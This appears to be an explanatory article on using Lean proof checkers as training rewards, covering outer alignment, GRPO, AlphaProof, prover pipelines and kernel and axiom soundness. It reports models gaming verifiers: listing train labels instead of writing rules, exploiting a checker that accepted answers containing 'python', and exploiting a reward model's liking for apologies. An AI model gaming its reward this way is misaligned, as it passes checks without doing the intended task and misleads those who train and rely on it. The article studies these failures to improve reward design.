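# Formal proof checkers as a reward: the limiting case of outer alignment

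## Why would a proof checker be an outer aligned reward?

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs step by step. The best known in AI research is Lean, which is also a programming language. In recent years AI developers have used proof assistants to train language models, rewarding a model when it writes a proof that passes the check. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, counts AlphaProof among the successes of this method. AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

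A model trained by reward gets better at what the reward measures, which is usually close to what the designers want but not the same. Proof checkers seem to avoid this problem, because their developers built them to accept valid proofs and nothing else, and a valid proof seems to be exactly what someone who asks for a proof wants.

### Reward, policy and outer alignment

In reinforcement learning a model produces an output, some procedure turns the output into a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The model's way of behaving is its *policy*: for each prompt x, a probability for every possible output y. If r(x, y) is the reward, then a policy π earns on average

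V(π) = E[r(x, y)],

where x comes from the training prompts and y from the policy. An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats on this average. When the reward is always 0 or 1, as with a pass-or-fail check, V(π) is simply the probability of a pass. Nobody expects real training to reach an optimal policy. The idea is useful because it shows where a reward leads if a model follows it all the way.

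*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) splits the problem of getting a model to do what people want into two. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intend. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the training objective and the objective the trained model pursues, if it pursues one. The paper's example of an inner failure is an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in the training set is red. The reward matches what the programmers intend, but the agent could get the same training score by learning to head for doors or for red things. If it learned to head for red things, it would go to the wrong objects in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

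So outer alignment is a property of the reward, and inner alignment a property of the trained model. A plain working definition of the first is enough for most purposes: **a reward is outer aligned if doing as well as possible on it is what the designers want.** (Researchers have written stricter definitions, and these do not all agree.)

### Statement and proof

Here is a complete Lean theorem, an example of Tan's set on three lines:

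```
theorem symmetry_example
    (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  exact h.symm
```

The first line names the theorem, and the second states it. In the statement, a and b are natural numbers, h labels the assumption that a equals b, and the part after the colon is the conclusion that b equals a. The `:=` separates the statement from the proof. On the third line, `h.symm` is the assumption with its two sides swapped, and `exact` supplies it as the whole proof.

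Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". Checking a proof therefore means checking that the object has the right type. Commands like `exact`, called tactics, only build the object, and a small core program called the kernel checks it. If the third line read `exact h`, Lean would reject the theorem, because h is a proof of a = b, not of b = a.

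*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) distinguishes translating an informal theorem into a Lean statement that captures its meaning from proving an existing Lean statement. Lean can automatically check only the second. If someone had typed a = a as the conclusion on the second line, Lean would accept the one-word proof `rfl` (everything equals itself), and the theorem would still be named `symmetry_example`.

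### How much a pass guarantees

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) groups unit tests, compilers, simulators and proof assistants together as verifiable criteria that replace noisy proxies. These criteria are not equally good rewards, and one way to rank them is by what must be true of an output that gets full marks.

To use a learned model of human preferences as a reward, developers train a second network to predict which outputs people will prefer, and use its score as the reward. A high reward guarantees only that this network scored the output highly, and its prediction can be wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour answers containing apologies. The policy exploited this pattern until training collapsed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found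 that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a stronger reward model.

A program that compares the model's final answer with a reference answer gives a more reliable reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that when rule-based checkers of this sort accept a mathematical answer, they are right at least 99% of the time. But they check only the answer, not the reasoning that led to it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a model that wrongly computes x = −5 when the true value is 5, but gets full marks because the question asks for |x|.

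Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. A pass guarantees correct behaviour on those inputs. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-Bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and found 23 tasks in its Lite version whose original tests were too weak. Of 599 AI-written repairs that had passed on those tasks, 170 turned out to be wrong. The same thing happens during training. In an experiment that *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports, 8.8% of the programs that earned a reward failed a stricter set of tests, and an audit confirmed that close to half of such failures were really wrong code. (The rest included cases where the stricter tests were themselves at fault.)

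A proof checker ranks above all of these because a pass covers every step of the argument and every case included in the statement. The little theorem above holds for all natural numbers, including the ones nobody would think to test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) puts sound formal verifiers in the top tier of its ranking, with executable tests below them and model opinion in the bottom tier, and calls formal theorem proving the "purest case" of research with a built-in verifier. Tan describes proof checkers as an "ideal reward signal" for correctness. They also have a practical benefit for human oversight, according to *Asking the Right Question* (2026), because a person reads the short part of the argument and the machine checks the long, mechanical part.

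The order of the two middle rungs is debatable, since answer matching makes few false acceptances by its own criterion. The proof checker's place on the top rung is harder to dispute. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns about the weaknesses of proof assistants. One commenter on the essay agreed but still thought proof assistants were much closer to robust than other systems, and therefore promising to train against.

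This is why the proof checker is a limiting case. It removes the usual causes of a bad reward, such as an inconsistent judge or too few tests. If the reward still differs from what people want, judging proofs more accurately will not fix that.

### An exact check of the wrong property

A reward can be exact and deterministic without being outer aligned. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) showed this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle gives facts about some trains and their cars (train0 has a red car, train1 has a blue one) and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier checks that the rule picks out every eastbound train and no westbound one.

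Some models listed the trains' labels instead of writing a rule: train0 is eastbound, train1 is eastbound, and so on. The list passes because it yields the right trains. To catch it, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars, kept colours and other attributes the same, and checked the same answer against the renamed puzzle. A real rule still works, but a list that mentions train0 fails because no train has that name any more.

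Helff and colleagues used 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four tiers of difficulty. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed the first check and failed the second on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. GPT-5 mini, set to high reasoning effort, did so on 59 of them, and the full GPT-5 did so on only 4 of all 1,000. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has this car, or this one, or this one". GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never took the shortcut. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers, but the comparison between models supports this only weakly, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models that did have such training took no shortcuts either.

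Their training experiment is much better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each. The runs differed only in the reward, which one copy earned on the original puzzle and the other on the renamed one. In the first run, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then diverged, ending about 3.5 points apart out of a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one fairly small model, but it is hard to see what other than the reward could have caused the gap.

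The first verifier correctly tested whether an answer yields the right labels, so it accepted a list of those labels. Its designers also wanted the answer to be a rule, but they didn't make the verifier check for that.

A proof checker does better here, because whether a statement follows from the axioms is very close, though not identical, to what people want to know when they ask whether the statement is true. A model also cannot pass off a list of examples as a proof about all natural numbers.

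### The four-link chain

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, asked how someone could come to believe Fermat's last theorem on the strength of some computer files. He separated two questions. Are the files really a derivation in the given formal system? A machine can answer that. Does the thing derived mean what its author claims? No machine can answer that, because one side of the comparison is informal. He also insisted that he was talking about derivability and not about truth. With the software and the question of truth set out separately, his distinction becomes a chain of four claims:

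1. **Accepted.** The reward pipeline (all the software between the model's output and the reward) returns a pass.
2. **Derivable.** The formal statement follows from the accepted axioms.
3. **True.** The formal statement is true of the numbers, sets or other objects it speaks about.
4. **Intended.** The result that people meant the statement to express holds.

The designers want the fourth claim to be true, but the reward depends on the first. The reward correctly specifies what they want only if each claim always implies the next.

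Each step can fail. A bug in the software can let an invalid proof through, so that a statement is accepted but not derivable. The kernel is meant to prevent this. A Lean file can add a new axiom, and if that axiom is false, false statements become derivable. The last step can fail even when the earlier ones hold. For example, suppose a statement begins "let n be a natural number less than 0". No such number exists, so any conclusion follows, and the theorem is worthless even though it is accepted, derivable and true.

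Lean's own reference manual acknowledges that Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the intended statement. The Lean community's guidelines, *Did you prove it?*, point out how easy it is to write a complicated formula and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` when it does not state the Riemann hypothesis. The philosophers DeDeo and Duede (2026) likewise argue in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* that a formal derivation justifies an ordinary proof's conclusion only if it adequately represents that proof.

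How much harm a rare failure in the chain does depends on whether the policy can find it. Gupta and Joshi compare two experiments on mathematics problems. In one, the experimenters flipped the reward on 40% of the questions, and a model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In the other, Egashira and colleagues planted a single flaw in a checker for arithmetic tasks, so that it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The trained model correctly solved only 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound checker. Unlike random errors, a consistent flaw is something a policy can learn to exploit instead of solving the problems.

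### When a wanted result earns nothing

The chain can also fail in the other direction, giving a reward of 0 when the intended result is true. Suppose people want a proof that every positive whole number is one more than some natural number, but whoever writes the Lean statement forgets the word "positive". The statement is then false for 0, so no honest proof can pass. Even if the statement is right, a model with a correct argument in ordinary mathematical prose gets 0, the same reward as for nonsense, if it cannot spell out a step that a human reader would accept without further detail. Tan notes a similar problem in Dafny, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them, where a correct program with a correct specification can fail to verify because the author has not supplied enough intermediate facts.

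Lower-ranked rewards also have this problem, often for more trivial reasons. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that the reliability of widely used answer checkers varies by 41 percentage points, mostly because of how they handle whitespace. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

A wrongful 0 does not itself reward anything bad, and often it only wastes effort. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same problem, and when all of them score 0, the model learns nothing from the comparison. But if the statement is unprovable and the pipeline has an exploitable flaw, the only attempts that earn a reward on that problem are those that exploit the flaw.

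## How is a model trained on machine-checked proofs?

Developers usually start from a language model that has already learned from a large amount of mathematics and code. They then repeat one loop many times:

1. Collect formal statements to prove.
2. Have the model write several attempted proofs of each statement.
3. Compile every attempt in Lean.
4. Give an attempt 1 if it compiles as a complete proof and 0 if it doesn't.
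5. Adjust the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely.

Statements are hard to collect because people have written only a tiny fraction of the world's mathematical problems in Lean. Developers produce more through autoformalization, in which a model translates ordinary mathematical text into Lean, though it sometimes misstates the problem.

The simplest way to adjust the model is *expert iteration*. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes using it for the first stage of training a prover at the Chinese company DeepSeek. In each round, the best model so far attempts the problems that are still unsolved. The developers add the proofs that Lean accepts to a set of examples and train the next model to imitate the whole set. They discard the failed attempts, so the model never learns directly from its mistakes.

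### Group-relative policy optimization

For the second stage Ren and colleagues used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which learns from failures too. It compares several attempts at the same statement. If G attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, then attempt i gets the *advantage*

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std(r) is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt with a positive advantage, and lowers it for a negative one. A larger advantage means a stronger push.

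*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) gives the full objective. The objective also limits how much a single update gains from changing a token's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model.

Suppose the model writes eight proofs of a statement and Lean accepts two. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each accepted proof gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

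The formula uses only the rewards, so an attempt's advantage doesn't depend on how it earned its 1. If one of the two accepted proofs is real and the other passed only because of a bug, both get an advantage of +1.73. The false proof also lowers the real one's advantage, which would have been +2.65 if the real proof had been the only success.

In general, if a fraction p of the attempts pass, each passing attempt gets √((1 − p)/p), which grows as passes become rarer. This would be desirable if all passes were honest, because the model can learn the most from a rare proof of a hard theorem. But training also reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems the model can't otherwise solve. If seven honest attempts fail and one exploit passes, the exploit gets +2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38.

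When all the attempts in a group fail or all pass, every reward equals the mean, so the rewards don't make any attempt more or less likely. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, leave both kinds of group out of training.

Developers therefore choose statements of medium difficulty. Ji and colleagues had their model try each candidate statement eight times and kept those it proved one to four times, which left 3,800 statements for one version of their prover and 1,700 for another. Ren and colleagues likewise chose problems that were hard but solvable for their model. They sampled 8,192 proofs at each step, 32 for each of 256 problems.

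Filtering by difficulty also removes most unprovable statements, because no attempted proof of them passes the checker. It would keep an unprovable statement if a flaw in the checking sometimes let the model's proof pass.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof. Its design follows AlphaZero, the company's program for Go and chess. AlphaProof treats proving as a game in which a position is what remains to be proved and a move is a single tactic. A 3-billion-parameter network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a search program uses both to decide which lines of proof to explore.

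The training statements came from about 1 million problems in ordinary language. A fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini model translated these into about 80 million formal statements, often several for the same problem. People had formalized only about 3,500 of the statements used in this stage.

Hubert and colleagues argue that even a wrong translation is useful practice, because it is still a definite mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove, or to disprove by proving its negation. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements in a randomly chosen half of its attempts, and dropped a statement once it had disproved it.

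This helps with false statements, on which only exploits could earn reward before, because an honest attempt can now succeed on them too. It also means that AlphaProof's training reward does not depend on the last link of the chain, from a true statement to the intended result. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, human experts supplied that link by formalizing the five non-geometry problems by hand.

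AlphaProof also replaces the usual reward of 1 or 0 with one that subtracts 1 point for each tactic until the proof is complete, so the best possible policy finds short proofs. If a goal splits into parts, only the longest branch counts. For example, if the first tactic splits the goal into one part that takes three more tactics and another that takes five, the total is −6, not −9. According to Hubert and colleagues, this encourages the system to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

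AlphaProof uses Lean's results to filter its training data. The network learns to imitate the tactics in the proofs and disproofs that the search finds, and failed attempts are left out. In this respect AlphaProof is closer to expert iteration than to GRPO. Before accepting a result, the system runs ordinary Lean on the complete file and confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because the software uses an extra axiom during the search to close goals that it has temporarily set aside.

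For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training after it receives the problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the target statement, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. AlphaProof then runs its training loop on the variants and the target together. It needed two to three days of this for each of the three Olympiad problems it solved. On 189 problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for undergraduates, AlphaProof solved 39.4% with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's TPU chips. The additional training raised this to 56.1% and used an average of 500 TPU days per problem.

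### Whole proofs, sketches and tools

Many other provers write a whole proof at once and send it to Lean at the end. This is simple, but a long proof gives the model many chances to make a mistake that ruins everything. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by breaking hard theorems into subgoals. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, to plan a proof in ordinary language and then write the plan as a Lean sketch. A toy sketch might look like this:

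```
theorem sketch_example (n : Nat) (h : n > 2) : n * n > 4 := by
  have h1 : n ≥ 3 := by sorry
  have h2 : n * n ≥ 9 := by sorry
  sorry
```

Each `have` line states an intermediate fact, and each `sorry` stands for a missing proof. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters tried to prove the facts one by one, using the earlier ones as assumptions. When it proved them all, their proofs combined into a complete proof of the original theorem. Ren and colleagues collected hundreds of such proofs for theorems that the smaller model could not prove directly, and joined each proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. The final prover learned from these examples before the GRPO stage. The intermediate facts also served as extra training problems.

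Early in the GRPO stage, the reward depended on more than whether Lean accepted the proof. The model often planned one set of lemmas and then wrote a proof with a different structure, so Ren and colleagues added a penalty for leaving out planned lemmas. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps, but a valid proof could now lose reward for departing from the plan.

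Other provers use Lean as a tool while they work. The model of Ji and colleagues can submit a draft while reasoning, read the error messages and revise the draft. With 128 attempts per problem, training two existing provers this way raised their scores by 3.2 and 2.0 percentage points on the test half of miniF2F, a set of 488 formalized problems mostly from school competitions. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) combined sketches with tools in a much larger model of 560 billion parameters, which learned both to translate problems into Lean and to prove them. Lean's feedback helps a model correct mistakes in a proof, but it would also help a model that had found half of an exploit to find the rest.

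### Rewarding individual tactics

A proof with forty good tactics and one bad one gets a reward of 0. Kim and Yun tried to use more of Lean's feedback by scoring each tactic. In an accepted proof, every tactic scores 1. In a rejected proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. The later tactics count as wrong even if Lean reports no error in them, because they continue a broken proof.

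Kim and Yun subtract the group's mean reward from each tactic's score and add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. That token is usually the tactic's name, which largely decides what the step will do. In the group of eight proofs above, the mean was 0.25, so the first token of each tactic in an accepted proof now gets 1.73 + 0.75 = +2.48. In a rejected proof, the first token of each tactic gets −0.88 before the first error and −0.93 from the error on. Sound steps in a failed proof therefore still become less likely, but by slightly less than unsound ones.

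The gains were modest. Kim and Yun started from STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters that solved 56.7% of the miniF2F test problems within 64 attempts. Training with both kinds of reward brought it to 59.2%, about twice the gain from ordinary GRPO. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the score with 64 attempts did not improve (19.1% before and 19.0% after). Training with tactic scores but no whole-proof reward left the miniF2F result almost unchanged, at 56.8%. Ji and colleagues had also tried to build a more detailed reward from Lean's feedback but did not get good results.

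One likely reason is that Lean can check whether a tactic is legal, but not whether it brings the proof closer to completion. A model can rewrite an equation back and forth indefinitely without causing an error. The scores −0.05 and −0.1 are also the researchers' choice, and Kim and Yun found that the best values vary somewhat between models and datasets.

### Benchmark results

Models are usually tested on PutnamBench, which now has 672 Putnam problems formalized in Lean. In 2025 DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 of the 658 problems then in the set. In March 2026 *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reported solving 41.5% of PutnamBench, with at most 220 attempts per problem, and 97.1% of the miniF2F test set. Smaller models remained far behind. In June 2026 *Pythagoras-Prover* reported solving 93 PutnamBench problems, with up to 2,048 attempts at each.

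Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* page reports that the prover solved all 672 benchmark problems in August 2026, at an average cost of about $74 each. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several other systems with perfect scores on the public leaderboard. In October, Lwin's *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reported the same result for $4.72 per problem.

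Lwin used Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, without training it to write proofs. The model runs as a coding agent that revises its proof until the checks pass and a second session of the model approves it. The typical problem took seven compilations. Lean's checks determine which proof the agent keeps but do not change the model. A false acceptance would still do harm, because the agent would stop and submit the bad proof.

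Harder tests have replaced the earlier ones. One is lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, whose problems are mostly known theorems from research mathematics. In November 2026 Axiom Prover, from the company Axiom Math, led with 264 solved. The solved problems include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which is about the dimension of sets that contain a line segment in every direction.

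### People and other models in the reward

Which proofs earn a reward depends on more than the kernel's check. Before training on a translated problem, the LongCat team had a model judge whether the Lean statement kept the original meaning, and discarded the statement if it didn't. So a model's opinion, the least reliable kind of reward, determined which theorems were used with the kernel, the most reliable kind. The team also added a check to catch proofs that changed the theorem or added their own axioms.

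Lean can take a long time to check a complicated proof, so developers stop it after a fixed number of seconds and give any proof it hasn't finished checking a reward of 0. Kim and Yun compared limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit produced the worst prover, because even fairly simple proofs ran out of time. The 15-second limit was best overall, and limits of 10 to 15 seconds sometimes beat 30. Kim and Yun suggest that a tight limit steers the model towards short, standard proofs, which carry over better to new problems.

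A different experiment favoured the longer limit. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) compared time limits of 60 and 13 seconds for a prover with 8 billion parameters. The model trained with the 60-second limit solved 62.4% of miniF2F on the first attempt, compared with 59.8% for the other. The right limit probably depends on the model and on how long its proofs are. With either limit, a proof earns the reward only if Lean can check it in the time allowed, so a valid proof that takes longer counts as a failure.

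In a third run of the same experiment, a learned predictor of Lean's verdict replaced Lean for more than half of the attempts. With 32 attempts per problem, the resulting prover solved 72.4% of miniF2F, compared with 71.3% for the one trained on Lean alone with the 60-second limit. The comparison is fair because Lean checked all the proofs in this final test. During training, however, most of the rewards no longer guaranteed that a proof was correct. The run lasted only one pass through the training problems, which may be too short for a model to find incorrect proofs that the predictor accepts.

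## What does a sound kernel guarantee?

When Lean itself gives the verdict, the reward depends on the kernel, the small program that checks the finished proof. People often call such a kernel *sound*, but the word has two meanings. A checker is sound if it accepts only real derivations in its formal system. A formal system is sound if it proves only true statements. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that neither implies the other. A correct checker can implement a system that proves something false, and a buggy checker can accept a bad proof in a system that proves only true statements. In the four-link chain, the step from "accepted" to "derivable" depends on the checker's soundness, and the step from "derivable" to "true" depends on the system's soundness.

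### Two designs for a trustworthy checker

Proof assistants are large programs, and large programs have bugs. Pollack recalls J Moore's remark that for years the code of the prover NQTHM was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs. Designers therefore try to make proof assistants "sound by construction" by putting everything that correctness depends on into one small part, so that no mistake elsewhere can produce a false theorem.

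One way to do this goes back to Robin Milner. His Stanford LCF of 1972 stored every proof in full, on a computer that dozens of researchers shared and that could address little more than 1 MB of memory. The next version, Edinburgh LCF, kept the theorems and threw away the proofs, as Paulson (2022) describes in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*. To make this safe, Milner made "theorem" a protected data type, which a program can create only by calling one of a fixed set of functions, each an axiom or a rule of inference. For example, one function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". A badly written tactic can fail or run forever, but it can't create a theorem except through these functions. The proof assistant Isabelle still uses this design, as Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel explain in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*.

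In the other design, the system writes out the full proof as a low-level *proof object*, which a small separate program can recheck. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk call this the de Bruijn criterion. Anyone who doubts a result can write their own checker, and then has to trust only that checker and the logic. An LCF system produces no proof object, so a sceptic has to trust its kernel.

Lean follows the second design. Its kernel does nothing except check proof objects, which Lean's users call proof terms.

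### From tactic to kernel

Here is a short theorem with a proof of two tactics:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Here p and q are any two propositions, and the theorem is that if "p and q" holds, then so does "q and p". The tactic `intro h` assumes p ∧ q and names the assumption h. Its two halves are `h.1` and `h.2`, and the angle brackets join them in the opposite order. Leaving out some details that Lean fills in, the tactics produce this proof term:

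```
fun (h : p ∧ q) => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The term is a function that turns any proof of p ∧ q into a proof of q ∧ p. The kernel checks it with general typing rules, which Carneiro sets out in *Lean4Lean*:

1. Inside the function, h is a proof of p ∧ q, so `h.right` is a proof of q and `h.left` is a proof of p.
2. `And.intro` takes a proof of one proposition and a proof of another, and returns a proof of both together. Here it returns a proof of q ∧ p.
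3. Assuming a proof of p ∧ q, the body of the function is a proof of q ∧ p. So the whole function has the type p ∧ q → q ∧ p.
4. This is the type in the theorem's statement, so the kernel accepts.

If a buggy tactic had joined the halves in their original order, the function would have had the type p ∧ q → p ∧ q, and the last step would have failed.

In the last step, two types match if they are written identically or if calculation turns one into the other. This is why `rfl` proves 2 + 2 = 4. The kernel evaluates the left side and gets 4. Such proofs are short, but the kernel has to contain the code that does the calculation.

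### How much belongs in the kernel?

Lean's kernel also has rules for inductive types, which people define by listing the ways to build their members. For example, the definition of the natural numbers says that zero is a natural number and that the successor of any natural number is too. Each definition adds its own rules for induction and recursion, so the kernel must check that the definition is legitimate.

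Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's developers, thinks Lean's kernel contains too much. He wrote *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) after Ramana Kumar had exploited a kernel bug to "refute" the Collatz conjecture, an open problem, in Lean. Lean's designers built the rules for inductive types and recursive functions into the kernel. Paulson quotes Bertrand Russell, who said that postulating what we want has the advantages of "theft over honest toil". In set theory, or in the simpler type theory that Isabelle/HOL uses, developers can derive these types and functions from a few basic principles. The work is tedious, but a mistake in it can't lead to a contradiction, because the small kernel still checks every step.

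Paulson also thinks that keeping proof objects for an independent check wastes memory. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, the independent checker nanoda also wrongly accepted the proof. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which follow Milner's design, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

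For the opposing case, Paulson links to a blog post by Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, which argues that a proof object is a certificate anyone can check independently. A Lean presentation from June 2026 adds that anyone can write a kernel and submit it to a public arena, where different results from two kernels expose a bug that neither would have revealed alone. Carneiro's work gives this some support. He wrote a second Lean kernel and found a soundness bug in the official one while working on a proof that his own was correct. This isn't quite the case Paulson was asking for, because Carneiro didn't find the bug by rechecking an accepted proof.

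Paulson seems right about large kernels. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Lean 4's kernel added faster arithmetic and more general inductive types, and these features introduced soundness bugs.

Paulson's case against proof objects is weaker, because Lean 3 had them too. Metamath also has them, and it is so simple that writing a checker for it is a weekend project, according to Carneiro's *Mathematics in the Computer* (2021). Proof objects also help when the prover is not trustworthy, because someone can recheck them on a computer that has never run the prover's code. Security engineering against deliberate cheating is a sensible precaution when the prover is a model rewarded for every accepted proof, though Paulson felt in 2022 that it "smacks of paranoia".

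### Lean's axioms and logical strength

Even a perfect kernel shows only that a statement follows from Lean's rules and axioms. Lean's *Axioms* page gives the three standard axioms:

- `propext : (a ↔ b) → a = b`. Two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b`. This lets people treat related objects as one. To build fractions out of pairs of whole numbers, for example, they relate (1, 2) to (2, 4), and the axiom makes the two resulting fractions equal.
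- `Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α`. If a type has at least one member, this supplies one, without any method for computing which.

Lean's library derives the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false, from these axioms.

Logicians usually measure the strength of a system like this against ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. *The Type Theory of Lean* (Carneiro, 2019) compares Lean with ZFC plus, for each number n, an axiom that at least n inaccessible cardinals exist. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that it can't be reached from smaller sets by the usual ways of making bigger ones, such as collecting all the subsets of a set. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that any exist. The comparison uses them because Lean has an infinite sequence of *universes*, types whose members are themselves types, and each new universe needs a much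 larger set to represent it. Any single proof uses only finitely many universes.

Carneiro showed that if this extended set theory is consistent, so is Lean. Benjamin Werner had already shown how to build models of set theory inside a type theory like Lean's, which gives the converse. The two systems are therefore *equiconsistent*, meaning that a contradiction in either would imply one in the other. Some of this strength does not depend on the axiom of choice. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) shows that type theory with excluded middle and no choice proves the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without choice.

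Carneiro's soundness proof was for Lean 3, and he warns that it no longer applies directly to Lean 4. Lean 4's more general inductive types and a new rule about structures change the theory significantly, although Sebastian Ullrich's work covers some of the changes. As of January 2026, nobody had written the soundness proof in a form a computer could check, according to the abstract of the conference talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026). Confidence in the logic therefore rests on proofs checked by human readers, a method Lean is meant to improve on.

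### The assumption that remains

All of these results have the form "if the set theory is consistent, then so is Lean". Nobody can drop the "if", because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It states that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can check its proofs. Lean's logic meets both conditions, so a valid Lean proof of its consistency would show that it is inconsistent. A stronger system can prove Lean consistent, but then the stronger system's consistency is in question, and so on.

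Kang and Kim argue that relying on such an assumption is still worthwhile, because it is a single statement that supports every proof in the system and that logicians have studied for a century. Carneiro adds that Gödel's theorem only rules out proving the logic consistent without a further assumption. It does not rule out proving that a kernel correctly implements its logic, which is what developers of verified kernels try to do.

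### Consistent but false

A consistent system never proves both a statement and its negation, but it can prove the false one. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) gives the example of ZFC with an added axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, this axiom is false, but the extended system is still consistent because ZFC can't prove its own consistency.

It is also an existence claim about natural numbers. Logicians can encode any proof as a number, and the claim is that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of ZFC. For each particular number, the system can prove that it does not encode such a proof, but the system also proves that some number does. A flawless checker for this system would therefore reward a model for proving something false.

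Consistency is enough for some other statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a consistent system proved the conjecture but it was false. Then some even number greater than 2 would not be the sum of two primes. A finite calculation would confirm this, and any system with basic arithmetic can turn that calculation into a proof. The system would then prove both the conjecture and its negation, so it would not be consistent. Kang and Kim give this argument for every statement of the form "all numbers pass this mechanical test".

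The twin prime conjecture does not have this form. It claims that beyond any number there is another pair of primes that differ by 2. If it is false, there is a last pair, but no finite calculation of this sort can show that a pair is the last. So a proof in a system known only to be consistent would not settle whether the conjecture is true.

### What a model adds

Carneiro's result is stronger than a consistency proof because he built a model of Lean in set theory. The model interprets every Lean type as a set, and every Lean theorem is true in it. He explained in a forum discussion, *Soundness of Lean/CIC* (Ozdemir, 2023), that Lean is therefore sound relative to the model.

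For theorems about numbers, it matters which numbers the model contains. If a model had extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones, they could make a false existence claim true in that model. Several participants in another discussion, *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?* (Rute, 2025), worked out why this doesn't happen here. The model's natural numbers exactly match the ordinary natural numbers of set theory, so whatever Lean proves about natural numbers is also a theorem of set theory.

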